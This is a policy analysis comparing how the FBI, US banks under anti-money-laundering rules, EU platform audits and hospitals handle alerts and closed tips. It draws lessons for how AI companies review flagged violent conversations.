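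Vague benchmarks are the more serious problem, because even a fully independent auditor would have to use them. The DSA requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks of their services, but does not define the phrase. The Oversight Board (2025) argues that this gives platforms and audit firms some freedom to decide what counts. It proposes using the human rights law test for limits on free speech, which requires a restriction to rest on clear rules, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The test would help auditors assess whether a platform removes too much, but it gives less guidance on when a threat is serious enough to report.

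BDO acknowledged that different acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results, but the audits at least make some benchmarks public. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a critique of the reports on 19 providers, lists the platforms' own definitions among the few useful disclosures. Because X has defined "promptly" as within 24 hours, a regulator can reject that figure or a journalist can compare it with a real case. Outsiders can't do this for an AI company that keeps its deadline private.

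The Commission can also reach a harsher view than the auditors. Meta (2024) reports that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit found full compliance and none was adverse. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the law by adding unnecessary steps for users who wanted to report illegal content, according to a Guardian article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025). The two results may be compatible, since they concern different periods and the auditors may not have found the reporting system fully compliant. But a high share of positive conclusions doesn't rule out a serious fault in one important process.

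Britain's Online Safety Act offers a partial alternative. It allows the regulator, Ofcom, to order or commission a report on a company from a "skilled person", an outside expert, and to carry out its own inspections and audits. Ofcom can therefore focus an examination on decisions that worry it, including ones the company would not have chosen to show an auditor.

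## The FBI's closed tip before the Parkland shooting

On 5 January 2018 a woman called the FBI to warn that a young man she knew, Nikolas Cruz, might attack a school. The FBI closed her tip without investigating it. Forty days later Cruz killed 17 people and injured 17 more at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida.

The shooting led Congress and the FBI to examine how staff had handled the call and closed the tip. The Justice Department's inspector general later audited how the FBI closes cases in general.

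### Two tips about the same person

The main public account is the FBI deputy director's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee a month after the shooting, *Statement of David Bowdich* (Bowdich, 2018). Bowdich testified that the FBI takes tips from the public through its Public Access Line, a call centre in West Virginia. In 2017 about 160 staff there handled some 765,000 calls and 735,000 emails, or more than 25 tips per employee per day even if nobody took a day off. Bowdich estimated that one call in ten became a lead (WHYY, *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress*), which means about 690,000 calls a year did not become leads.

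The earlier of the two tips about Cruz came by email on 25 September 2017. A video blogger in Mississippi reported that a user named "Nikolas Cruz" had commented on one of his YouTube videos, "Im going to be a professional school shooter." Tip-line staff opened a case in Guardian, the FBI's database for tracking possible threats, and assigned it to the FBI's Jackson office. An agent and a local officer interviewed the blogger, took a screenshot and searched FBI databases and public sources. They could not identify the commenter, and the FBI closed the case on 11 October.

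Nobody had asked YouTube who owned the account. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018), the agents could have asked but believed local federal prosecutors were unlikely to approve the request.

The January caller, a close friend of the Cruz family, supplied information the Mississippi agents had lacked, including Cruz's name. She said that he had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals and wanted to kill people. She feared he would "shoot up a school". She said she had also told the Parkland police and just wanted someone to look into it.

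The operator searched the FBI's databases after the call and found the closed Mississippi case. She consulted her supervisor, and they closed the tip. They did not tell the FBI's Miami office or the Parkland police about it.

The FBI seems to have discounted the call for two reasons. First, the caller knew of no specific plan for a school shooting, so the FBI did not consider the call a direct threat, according to people who described a private congressional briefing to CNN (2018). OpenAI's reviewers reasoned similarly when they found no imminent planning in the Tumbler Ridge account. Second, the FBI had not labelled the old case a national security threat.

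The FBI's reason for closing the old case therefore mattered. Bowdich testified that the agent closed it because he could not identify the writer. The inspector general later wrote that the FBI had found no link to terrorism. If the file had read "threatening, writer unknown", the January call would have identified the writer, because the caller knew who Nikolas Cruz was. A reader who saw only "no link to terrorism" could conclude that Cruz was harmless.

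How much the operator told her supervisor remains uncertain. The committee found that they did not document their conversation, and they later gave differing accounts of it, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018). Investigators had full access to both people within weeks of the decision but could not establish why the two had closed the tip.

### What the FBI blamed and what it changed

Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that staff should have sent the January tip to the Miami office (MPR News, *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect*, 2018). Bowdich at first suggested to reporters that the cause was bad judgement (Associated Press, 2018). The FBI's internal review, later released in heavily redacted form, also attributed the failure to how the tip line worked. According to Inside Edition's *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About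 Nikolas Cruz*, staff focused more on collecting information quickly and moving to the next call than on the quality of the information, and the line did not regularly share tips with other agencies. The committee had learned that the January operator asked none of the standard probing questions.

If speed was the problem, replacing one operator would have changed little. By March 2018 the FBI had doubled the number of agents who supervised the tip line's civilian staff. In November it described further changes in a letter to the Florida commission investigating the shooting:

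- It would hire at least 62 more people, according to WLRN's *FBI Will Upgrade Tipline, Add Staff After Missing Warnings* (2018), and CNN reported that 12 supervisory agents would join the line.
- One tier of staff would take nuisance calls and general questions, and another would take calls about possible crimes, terrorism and threats to life.
- Software would search call transcripts for words on a list of threat terms. If the operator's summary contained even one of them, a supervisory agent had to review the call, including calls that the operator thought worthless.
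- A quality team would review every call about a threat to life or terrorism, and some others.

The word list is the most interesting change because it stops operators from dismissing a worrying call alone. It would almost certainly have caught the January call. But the operator did consult a supervisor in January, and they still closed the tip. A second review helps only if the reviewer sees more than the operator's summary, which is why the transcript matters. It is also unclear how many harmless calls contain a listed word, and therefore how closely the agents can read each transcript.

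The committee reported that the FBI's preliminary review had also recommended better documentation of talks between operators and supervisors. Neither CNN nor WLRN mentions such a rule among the changes in the letter. Keeping these records would have taken little effort, and they might have made clear what happened in January.

The FBI also extended Guardian, which it had built for terrorism, to cover other threats to life. Since January 2019, field offices have had to take all necessary steps to assess and reduce such a threat within 24 hours. By comparison, Anthropic took more than three days to call the San Francisco police about the threat to its chief executive.

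Outsiders learned about the case slowly. The commission's chairman had asked the FBI to testify in person and expected details of its internal investigation, but he received a two-page letter with no specifics about the missed tips.

Survivors and the families of 16 of the dead sued the government. In March 2022 the Justice Department announced that it had settled all 40 cases for $127.5 million, without admitting fault. The settlement therefore left open whether closing the tip was legally negligent.

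### The audit of closed cases

The Mississippi agents had closed a Guardian assessment, a limited inquiry the FBI can open without firm evidence of a crime. By 2017 the FBI knew that closing an assessment could be a serious mistake. The Justice Department's inspector general counted at least six attacks by people the FBI had previously assessed or investigated. In one attack, Esteban Santiago killed five people at Fort Lauderdale airport in January 2017, five weeks after the FBI closed its assessment of him.

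The following month the FBI's deputy director ordered the first national re-review of closed assessments. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts* (2020), each field office re-read every assessment it had closed from 2014 to 2016, using a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether staff had searched the right databases and interviewed the person. Managers at headquarters then checked a sample of at least 10%, leaving out cases the field office had already marked as deficient.

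The re-review found that 6% of the closed assessments needed more investigation. The number of cases is redacted. The most common faults included missing interviews, inadequate database checks, and failures to warn local authorities or to record the warning.

The true share of deficient closures may have been higher. Field offices found 92% of the deficient cases in their own work, and headquarters found the other 8%, which is about 0.5% of all closed assessments. If headquarters checked 10% of all closed assessments, about one in 20 of the cases it checked had a fault that the field office had missed. At that rate, the true share would have been near 10%. If headquarters checked 20%, the estimate falls to about 8%.

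This estimate is rough because the sample was not random. Managers could choose which cases to review, and one told the auditors that he chose "easy" and "less complex" ones, which would hide faults. Another found problems at one office and enlarged the sample there, which would make faults look more common. The FBI could have drawn cases at random with no extra resources and learned how far to trust its field offices' judgement of themselves.

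The FBI was slow to fix these faults. About a year after the re-review ended, the auditors visited two field offices and found that both had taken no action on some deficient cases, or had started on them only weeks before the visit. When headquarters checked nationally, it found that offices had still not acted on nearly 40% of the deficient cases 18 months after the FBI learned of the problems.

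Headquarters had assumed the field offices were dealing with the cases and had no formal process for checking. Some offices said headquarters never explained what was wrong with the cases it had marked, so they had to guess. Officials did not know why the follow-up had failed and told the auditors it was unnecessary to find out. OpenAI's promised re-review of old flags could fail in the same way unless each case is assigned to someone with a deadline.

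When staff eventually returned to the neglected cases, they decided that only 66% needed more work. The other third of these "deficient" closures were therefore acceptable, and the original 6% may include other false alarms. Some of the cases that needed more work led to full investigations. The audit does not show how many of the people involved were dangerous.

The re-review also left open whether the FBI should look for new information about people whose cases it had handled properly. The FBI's lawyers told field offices not to run fresh database searches on them, to protect the privacy and civil liberties of people already cleared. The Chicago and New York offices ran the searches anyway, and New York reopened a small percentage of its cases. Headquarters ran the same searches on two other offices' cases and had found nothing new after covering 63% of them.

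There are reasonable arguments for and against revisiting closed cases. People can turn violent after an assessment ends, but repeated searches make an unfounded tip grounds for lasting surveillance. The Justice Department's inspector general asked the FBI to decide whether all its offices should revisit closed cases, and the FBI agreed to make that decision. The inspector general still listed the recommendation as open in August 2025, more than five years later.

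An AI company faces the same choice when it reviews old flags. It can check only whether a reviewer judged the conversation properly at the time, or it can also read what the user has written since. Reading the later messages would find more danger but intrude on many more harmless people.

Even if the FBI had repeated the national re-review a year later, it could not have found the January call, because staff had marked the call as having no value and nobody had opened an assessment for a reviewer to re-read. A re-review that covers only opened assessments will miss the calls that staff dropped at triage, which were about nine in ten.

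### Hindsight bias and how a post-mortem can limit it

Investigators who examined the January call already knew that 17 people had died, which made it hard to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by its outcome and to see the outcome as more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. He told some groups how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had been told none, and they were largely unaware of the effect.

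Outcomes also affect how professionals judge each other's work. In 1991 the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and colleagues asked other anaesthetists to rate the care in a set of case histories. The raters judged the same care appropriate less often when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

Ron Hosko, a former assistant director of the FBI, told a reporter after the shooting that agents had handled the September tip appropriately (WGLT). The YouTube comment gave no time, place or target. Bowdich, however, testified that the FBI should have done more about both tips. The most criticised decision was not asking YouTube who owned the account, but this was apparently not unusual. In its audit, DOJ OIG found that some offices had closed assessments without seeking records of suspicious online accounts, and saw no fault in this when they re-read the assessments. Some blamed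 their local prosecutors' standards, much as the Mississippi agents had. The agents who closed the September tip may therefore have followed ordinary practice, which may itself have been poor.

The case against the January closure is stronger, since the caller named a person, described his guns and threats, and feared a particular kind of attack. Bowdich told the House committees that she had given the FBI enough to open an inquiry, but he too said this after the shooting. To show that the decision was bad at the time, investigators would have to learn how competent staff judge such a call without knowing what happened next.

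Investigators can test this in a post-mortem. They first rebuild the file as it stood when staff made the decision. They then mix it with, say, 19 other closed tips that share specific features with it, such as a named person with guns and a worried caller who knows the family, but that were not followed by any known violence. Reviewers who don't know which file is which decide separately whether to forward each one, and the pattern of their decisions helps explain the failure.

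| Fatal case | Similar harmless cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers pass it on | They close most of them | Staff misjudged a case that stood out |
| Most reviewers pass it on | They pass on most of them too | The usual threshold was too high, or the reviewers are being overcautious |
| Most reviewers close it | They close most of them | Little in the file marked the case as dangerous |

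Most American reviewers would recognise the Parkland file, so investigators would have to change names and details or find reviewers abroad. Reviewers who suspect that one file ended in deaths will look for it, so some batches should contain no fatal case, and reviewers should be told this. The other 19 files also have to resemble the Parkland call closely, because any reviewer could pick it out from a batch of minor complaints, and the test would then be uninformative.

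Investigators can also use the harmless files to estimate how much work a lower threshold would add. If 1% of the 690,000 calls that went no further in 2017 resembled the January call, passing them all on would have given each of the FBI's 56 field offices about one more tip every three days. If the share were 10%, each office would have had more than three extra tips a day. The FBI would have had little excuse for closing such calls at the lower rate, but at the higher rate a supervisor might reasonably have worried about the agents' workload.

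Reviewers who see only the file can't judge what staff failed to collect. The January operator did not ask the standard questions, so her notes would understate how much she could have learned. Investigators should check whether staff skipped the same steps in harmless cases too. The FBI's 2016 study of Guardian had no such comparison. It produced 25 recommendations after examining two assessments, including that of Ahmad Rahami, who had just carried out attacks in New York and New Jersey. Two cases can't show whether agents skip interviews just as often when a case ends harmlessly. The national re-review the next year was better suited to finding this out, because it covered every closed assessment in three years, and nearly all the people in them had attacked nobody.

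A post-mortem may find that a closure was wrong without showing that a better decision would have saved anyone. The House committees suggested that sharing the tips with local police might have prevented the shooting. But the Broward County sheriff's office had received its own warning about Cruz the previous November, and deputies reportedly did not write it up. According to WPXI, Bowdich told the senators, "I'm not sure we could have stopped this act", and added that it would have been nice to try.

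## How banks decide which money-laundering alerts to report

US banks must tell the government about customers whose transactions look suspicious, and each bank decides which ones do. Its software raises many more alerts than its staff report, so most decisions are to close an alert, as they are at an AI company. But at a bank, federal examiners can pick some of the closed alerts and ask the bank to justify closing them.

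The duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US law against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income). Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, which keeps them in a database that police and regulators can search.

### From alert to report

Suppose a café owner deposits about $9,000 in cash six times in two weeks. Banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some people split their deposits to stay below that figure, which is a crime called structuring. The bank's software has a rule for this pattern, so it raises an alert.

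The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators set common standards, publishes a manual for examiners. The manual's chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* sets out what should happen next. An analyst, who at some banks now has help from AI software, compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the café. The deposits may have an innocent explanation, just as an inheritance or a house sale can explain a sudden large credit. If the analyst finds none, an investigator researches the customer further and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report.

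The recommendation goes to a final decision-maker, who may be one person or a committee. A bank that uses a committee should have a clear process for resolving disagreements. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it had such a process when its staff disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account.

A bank must file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. In the last case, the bank must also know of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. Staff do not have to prove a crime or even identify which one it might be.

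Under this test, a bank must report a strange transaction it can't explain, whereas OpenAI's reviewers may close a case if they can't tell whether a violent conversation is serious, because the company requires an "imminent and credible" risk. Banks can use a lower threshold partly because a report usually goes into a database rather than sending officers to someone's home.

However, deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with four bank regulators. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the café owner is deliberately avoiding the limit.

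#### The deadline

The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, it must also phone the authorities immediately.

The 30 days start once someone has reviewed the activity and has reason to consider it suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. Before that, the bank only has to finish its review in a "reasonable period of time". An unopened alert therefore has no fixed legal deadline, and a bank's longest delays can happen before the 30 days begin.

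#### Secrecy and legal protection

The bank is not allowed to tell the café owner about the report. If the owner's lawyer subpoenas it, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. Staff can't confirm that no report exists, either. This secrecy keeps a suspect from moving the money or destroying evidence, but an innocent customer can't correct a mistake in a report they don't know about.

Federal law also protects banks and their employees from civil claims over the reports they file, including voluntary reports of activity below the legal threshold. It doesn't give equivalent protection to decisions not to report, and the law on child sexual abuse material has the same imbalance.

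Banks must keep each report and its supporting documents for five years after filing, and regulators and police can obtain them without a subpoena. This rule does not cover the files on alerts that staff closed without filing a report.

Filing a report doesn't oblige the bank to close the account. Police may ask the bank to keep it open so that they can trace the money, and the FFIEC advises banks to get such requests in writing, with a purpose and an end date.

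### What examiners check

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator whose examiners use the FFIEC manual, supervises many large banks. According to the manual, examiners may first map a bank's process and then follow one alert through every step.

Examiners also choose some customers' accounts, read two or three months of statements, and look for unusual activity themselves. If they find any, they check whether the software detected it and ask managers to explain it. This can uncover activity that never triggered an alert.

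Examiners test the staff's judgement by reviewing a sample of decisions, including decisions not to file. They determine whether each decision was reasonable, adequately documented and made in time. By contrast, BDO's published test of whether X enforced its rules diligently did not include any moderation decisions.

Examiners choose their samples by risk, looking harder at a bank with weak software, past violations or a recent merger. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often the bank as a whole makes mistakes. That would require a random sample.

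FFIEC also tells examiners to focus on the bank's process, because it considers the decision to file "inherently subjective". If the bank followed a sound process and decided not to report a customer, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure to report was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This gives banks some protection if the customer later turns out to be a criminal.

Besides the examiners' testing, the bank must arrange its own independent tests, using an outside firm or employees who are not involved in the work. Someone independent should also check that the monitoring software detects suspicious activity and that its thresholds make sense. Examiners must also verify that the number of alerts is not "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

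### Must a bank record why it did not report?

The FFIEC manual still states that banks "should document" their decisions on whether to file a report, including the specific reason. But on 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the regulators announced that there is "no requirement or expectation" under the BSA to document a decision not to file. FinCEN wrote that it had only ever encouraged the practice. If a bank chooses to keep a record, a short statement will usually be enough, with more detail for complex investigations.

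The new guidance does not formally change any rule, but the law firm Davis Polk noted that the manual conflicted with it. A notice on the manual's web page now refers examiners to the guidance, but the old wording is still there below it. Examiners are still supposed to determine whether decisions not to file are "supported and reasonable", which is hard to do if the bank has written nothing down.

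The Treasury defends the change mainly by pointing to cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it addressed "pain points" for financial institutions, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. FinCEN's announcement (2025) quotes an official who wants banks to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and spend more on the most serious threats.

Explaining every closed alert could take a lot of staff time. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents big American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports. If staff spent five minutes explaining each closure, the work would take about 670 people a full year. Requiring long explanations could also lead to worse decisions, because an analyst who must write a page to close a doubtful case, but has legal protection for reporting it,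 has a reason to report it.

Unless analysts record their reasons, an examiner can't tell whether they judged an alert carefully and has to redo the analysis. The next analyst also needs those reasons, because the same customer may trigger another alert a month later. The FBI had this problem when the January caller reported Nikolas Cruz, because staff's understanding of the closed Mississippi case affected how they treated her call. Records can also reveal a bad habit shared by many analysts, which someone reading a single file might miss.

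Cost is a strong argument against long memos but a weak one against a single sentence, which is all FinCEN thinks most cases need. The argument is weakest when an investigator has already spent hours on a case, because writing one more paragraph adds little work. The regulators could have kept expecting a written reason in those cases and stopped expecting one for alerts that analysts close after a first look.

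### U.S. Bank: alerts limited to what staff could read

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest in the country, used software that scored customers' activity for risk. Banks usually investigate every alert above a chosen score, but U.S. Bank investigated a fixed number of alerts, starting with the highest-scoring customers. According to *Complaint* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018), the bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while it grew. It also had 22 rules that flagged specific patterns, and it capped alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most.

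The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were already "stretched dangerously thin".

#### Below-threshold testing

The bank knew what the caps made it miss because, from 2007, it carried out below-threshold testing, in which investigators read a sample of cases that fall just short of triggering an alert. If almost none of these cases deserve a report, the threshold is probably safe, but if many do, the bank should lower it.

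According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), when U.S. Bank checked samples of the alerts it normally ignored in the year to November 2011, an average of 50% led to a report. The prosecutors' complaint gives a range of 30% to 80% for the same period. In 2017, the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about one report for every 25 alerts they reviewed. The comparison is loose, but U.S. Bank seems to have been ignoring cases that were much more likely to be suspicious than the alerts other banks were reviewing.

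Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests showed it was failing to address a problem.

A consultant repeated the exercise in 2014 on 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 50%, but even 27% would have justified lower limits. An AI company would need much larger samples to test its detector for violent threats, since people planning attacks are far rarer than suspicious transactions. Sampling conversations that score just below the detector's cut-off would still be more efficient than sampling from all unflagged conversations, provided that the detector gives more dangerous conversations higher scores.

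The bank then had to re-examine old transactions in what regulators call a look-back. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, well below the rate in the earlier tests. The rate may have been lower because suspicious cases were less common further below the cut-off, but the look-back also covered money transfers and high-risk customers that the tests had not. The look-back examined only six-month periods, so the bank probably failed to file many more reports over the years the caps were in force.

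For 90 days after an alert on an account, U.S. Bank also prevented its rules from raising another, even if the first had led to a report. A review of just three rules, cited by FinCEN, found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. An AI company that ignores repeat flags on an account would lose the same kind of information.

#### Hiding the caps

The OCC had asked for an independent review of the bank's monitoring software, but the employee who ran the software wrote the review himself. He had a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that he was not really validating anything. The colleague read the document and confirmed that it made sense.

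Managers hid the caps from the OCC. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*), an employee left references to limited resources out of a meeting's minutes because he feared the regulator's reaction. The chief compliance officer removed the caps from a presentation to the chief executive. He also criticised a new anti-money-laundering officer for putting concerns about unmonitored transfers in an email to him. An outside examiner who relied only on the bank's minutes and presentations would have had little chance of finding the caps.

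#### An account closed without a report

The bank also mishandled a customer whom its staff had investigated properly. Scott Tucker ran an illegal lending business through accounts in the names of companies that Native American tribes nominally owned. In September 2011 an investigator told supervisors that Tucker seemed "quite the slippery individual" and was hiding behind shell companies. The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no report. It left Tucker's other accounts open and opened new ones, and more than $176 million from the business flowed in. The bank reported him only after prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013.

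Like OpenAI in June 2025, U.S. Bank removed some accounts and told nobody outside the company. But the evidence against Tucker was much stronger, and the law required the bank to file a report.

### TD Bank: activity that the software never read

U.S. Bank's tests could find missed cases because the software had scored them. At TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, the software did not monitor 92% of transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The gap included most checks and all domestic transfers through the network that American banks use for wages and bills. Sampling alerts or near-misses could not have revealed it, so an auditor would have had to list every kind of transaction and check which ones the software monitored.

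FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) shows how the monitoring gap lasted. Employees proposed monitoring the domestic transfers in 2012, but a senior manager refused. From 2018 the bank's yearly assessments wrongly recorded these transfers as covered, because nobody tested whether they were. The bank told staff not to add new monitoring rules "unless absolutely required" and called such work "regrettable spend".

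TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department, so FinCEN's other findings are the regulator's own conclusions. Several concern decisions that AI companies also have to make:

- **Unsuitable thresholds.** TD monitored Zelle, a service for small payments between individuals, with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule required at least $10,000 in five business days, while Zelle's own limit was $10,000 in 30 days.
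- **Changes in one direction.** In 2018 managers approved changes to the list of high-risk countries only if they would not increase the number of alerts. Staff could remove countries from monitoring but not add them.
- **Unread alerts.** The bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. When a senior executive expressed concern the next year, the global head of the programme suggested looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".
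- **Discouraged reports from staff.** Branch employees repeatedly reported customers who belonged to a laundering network. A manager told them to stop for six months because an investigation was already open, and some concluded that the activity must be acceptable.
- **A bad shortcut.** Investigators reviewing a group of supposed precious-metals companies closed alerts if the other party's name included a word such as "jewels". They assumed that two jewellery businesses would naturally trade with each other, even when there were other warning signs.

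A written reason for each closed alert could have exposed the "jewels" shortcut, since a tester could have searched for closures that relied on the other company's name. Written reasons would not have helped with the unmonitored transactions, which never reached an investigator.

TD's auditors did not catch these problems either. When they tested how the bank assessed its laundering risks, they checked whether controls existed but not whether staff used them properly.

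### The penalties

MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018) reports U.S. Bank's total of $613 million, which went to four authorities. The criminal settlement accounted for $528 million, including $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN received another $70 million, and the Federal Reserve (2018) received $15 million. TD's total was about $3.09 billion, according to the law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2024).

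| | U.S. Bank, 2018 | TD Bank, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main failure | Capped alerts and stopped testing below the caps | Left 92% of transaction volume unmonitored |
| Late reports | 2,121, covering more than $700 million | More than 6,000 because of backlogs, covering more than $500 million |
| Criminal case | Prosecutors deferred two charges against the parent company for two years | Guilty plea to conspiracy to commit money laundering, the first by a US bank |
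| Total penalties | $613 million | About $3.09 billion |
| Further measures | Yearly meetings with FinCEN for two years; orders to improve compliance and disclose fully to examiners | Five years' probation, a limit on growth and an independent monitor for four years |

The late reports in the table are only part of what TD missed. In all, FinCEN found that TD failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. A consultant is now reviewing TD's transactions from 2018 onwards and must finish by April 2027. TD has to file every report that the consultant, the monitor or FinCEN recommends, so it no longer has the final say on whether its old alerts stay closed. OpenAI has also promised to re-review old flags, but it will judge its own decisions.

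FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. A written warning from staff is much harder to dismiss if a manager can be personally fined for ignoring a test result.

### Defensive filing

Penalties for missing a report can also push banks to file too many. Suppose, using invented figures, that filing costs a bank $200 in staff time and that regulators discover and fine 5% of failures to report real laundering. Prosecutors in the U.S. Bank case cited a maximum fine of $100,000 for each missed report. With that fine, the bank saves money on average by filing whenever the chance of laundering is above 4%. FinCEN's order against TD cites a maximum of $278,937, which lowers the break-even point to 1.4%. Other filing costs and detection rates would change these percentages, but a higher fine would still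 lead the bank to file on weaker suspicions.

This is called defensive filing. The economist Előd Takáts analysed it in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper. In his model, police rely on a bank's reports to choose whom to investigate. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, and its reports become less useful to police. In the extreme case, it reports everything, and police learn no more about whom to investigate than if it had reported nothing. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would bear some of the cost of weak reports.

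Takáts's argument is compatible with the two cases, in which U.S. Bank and TD reported too little despite the risk of large fines. A bank decides separately how much activity to examine and what to do with the cases it has examined. Investigators are expensive, and regulators may not notice for years if a bank has too few of them. Filing a report on a case that staff have already read costs little, and the law protects the bank when it files. A bank can therefore file weak reports about the alerts it reads while missing strong cases among those it never opens.

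It is hard to measure how many reports are useful. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, police or other agencies followed up with the bank on a median of about 4% of reports. This figure, which critics of the system often cite, probably understates how many reports are used. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and a report that seemed worthless may matter years later when a second bank reports the same person. The institute also represents banks that would like to file fewer reports.

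The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2020 that 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal law enforcement agencies had used BSA reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. That is a share of people, not of reports, and it also counts use of the routine reports of large cash transactions. The two findings are compatible, because most investigators could use the database even if most reports in it go unread.

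The volume of suspicious activity reports makes it likely that many are never investigated. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Reading each for ten minutes would take about 400 people a full year, which the government could afford. Spending a week investigating each of just one in ten would take nearly 10,000 people a full year.

An innocent customer can lose their account because of a weak report, even if the report only sits in a database. TD considered closing accounts after a certain number of reports. Defensive filing would do more harm if it spread to reports of violent threats, because a weak referral can send police to someone's door.

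If lawmakers decide to penalise AI companies over missed threats, they could avoid much of this harm by fining companies for limiting flags to the number their staff can handle, ending a test because of its results, or hiding either practice from an examiner. A company could comply with those rules without referring more users to the police.

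## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Alert fatigue can cause an organisation to miss important alerts even when it has enough staff to open every one. Researchers have studied it most in hospitals, where bedside monitors and prescribing software warn staff all day. Teams that guard company networks against hackers have the same problem.

### An antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He usually took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day, but that evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets at once.

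Robert Wachter, a UCSF doctor, reconstructed the mistake in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and the blog Isegoria has reposted some of the main passages. Garcia weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kg. Jenny Lucca, the doctor, ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg. The difference was more than 5%, so the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, was not allowed to approve the order and asked Lucca to enter 160 mg instead. She typed 160, but the unit was still set to milligrams per kilogram.

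Lucca and then Chan each clicked past an overdose warning from the software, as Wachter recounts in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* Chan had just asked for a dose of 160, so the number in the order may have looked right to him. Colleagues had advised Lucca to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a US government primer on patient safety. In a month, UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 such pop-ups and its pharmacists about 160,000.

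The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and thought the dose seemed large. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed the dose. Garcia took the pills and hours later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

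The barcode scan could not have caught the error, because it compared the pills with an order that was already wrong. A second reviewer at an AI company would have the same weakness if they read only the first reviewer's summary of a conversation. Levitt's doubt was the best remaining safeguard, but acting on it meant interrupting a busy colleague.

### Too many alarms, and most of them false

The most detailed count of hospital alarms also comes from UCSF's intensive-care units. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults over 31 days for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. Of about 2.56 million alarms, including silent text messages, about 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

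Too many alarms are a problem even when the alarms are accurate. At 187 audible alarms per patient per day, a nurse with two patients who gave each alarm one minute would spend about a quarter of every shift on them.

Low precision gives staff a separate reason to stop responding, because they learn that most alarms are false. Four nurse scientists on Drew's team checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against other evidence, such as blood pressure, and found that 88.8% were false. Poorly chosen settings caused many unnecessary alarms, and a patient brushing their teeth could also trigger one.

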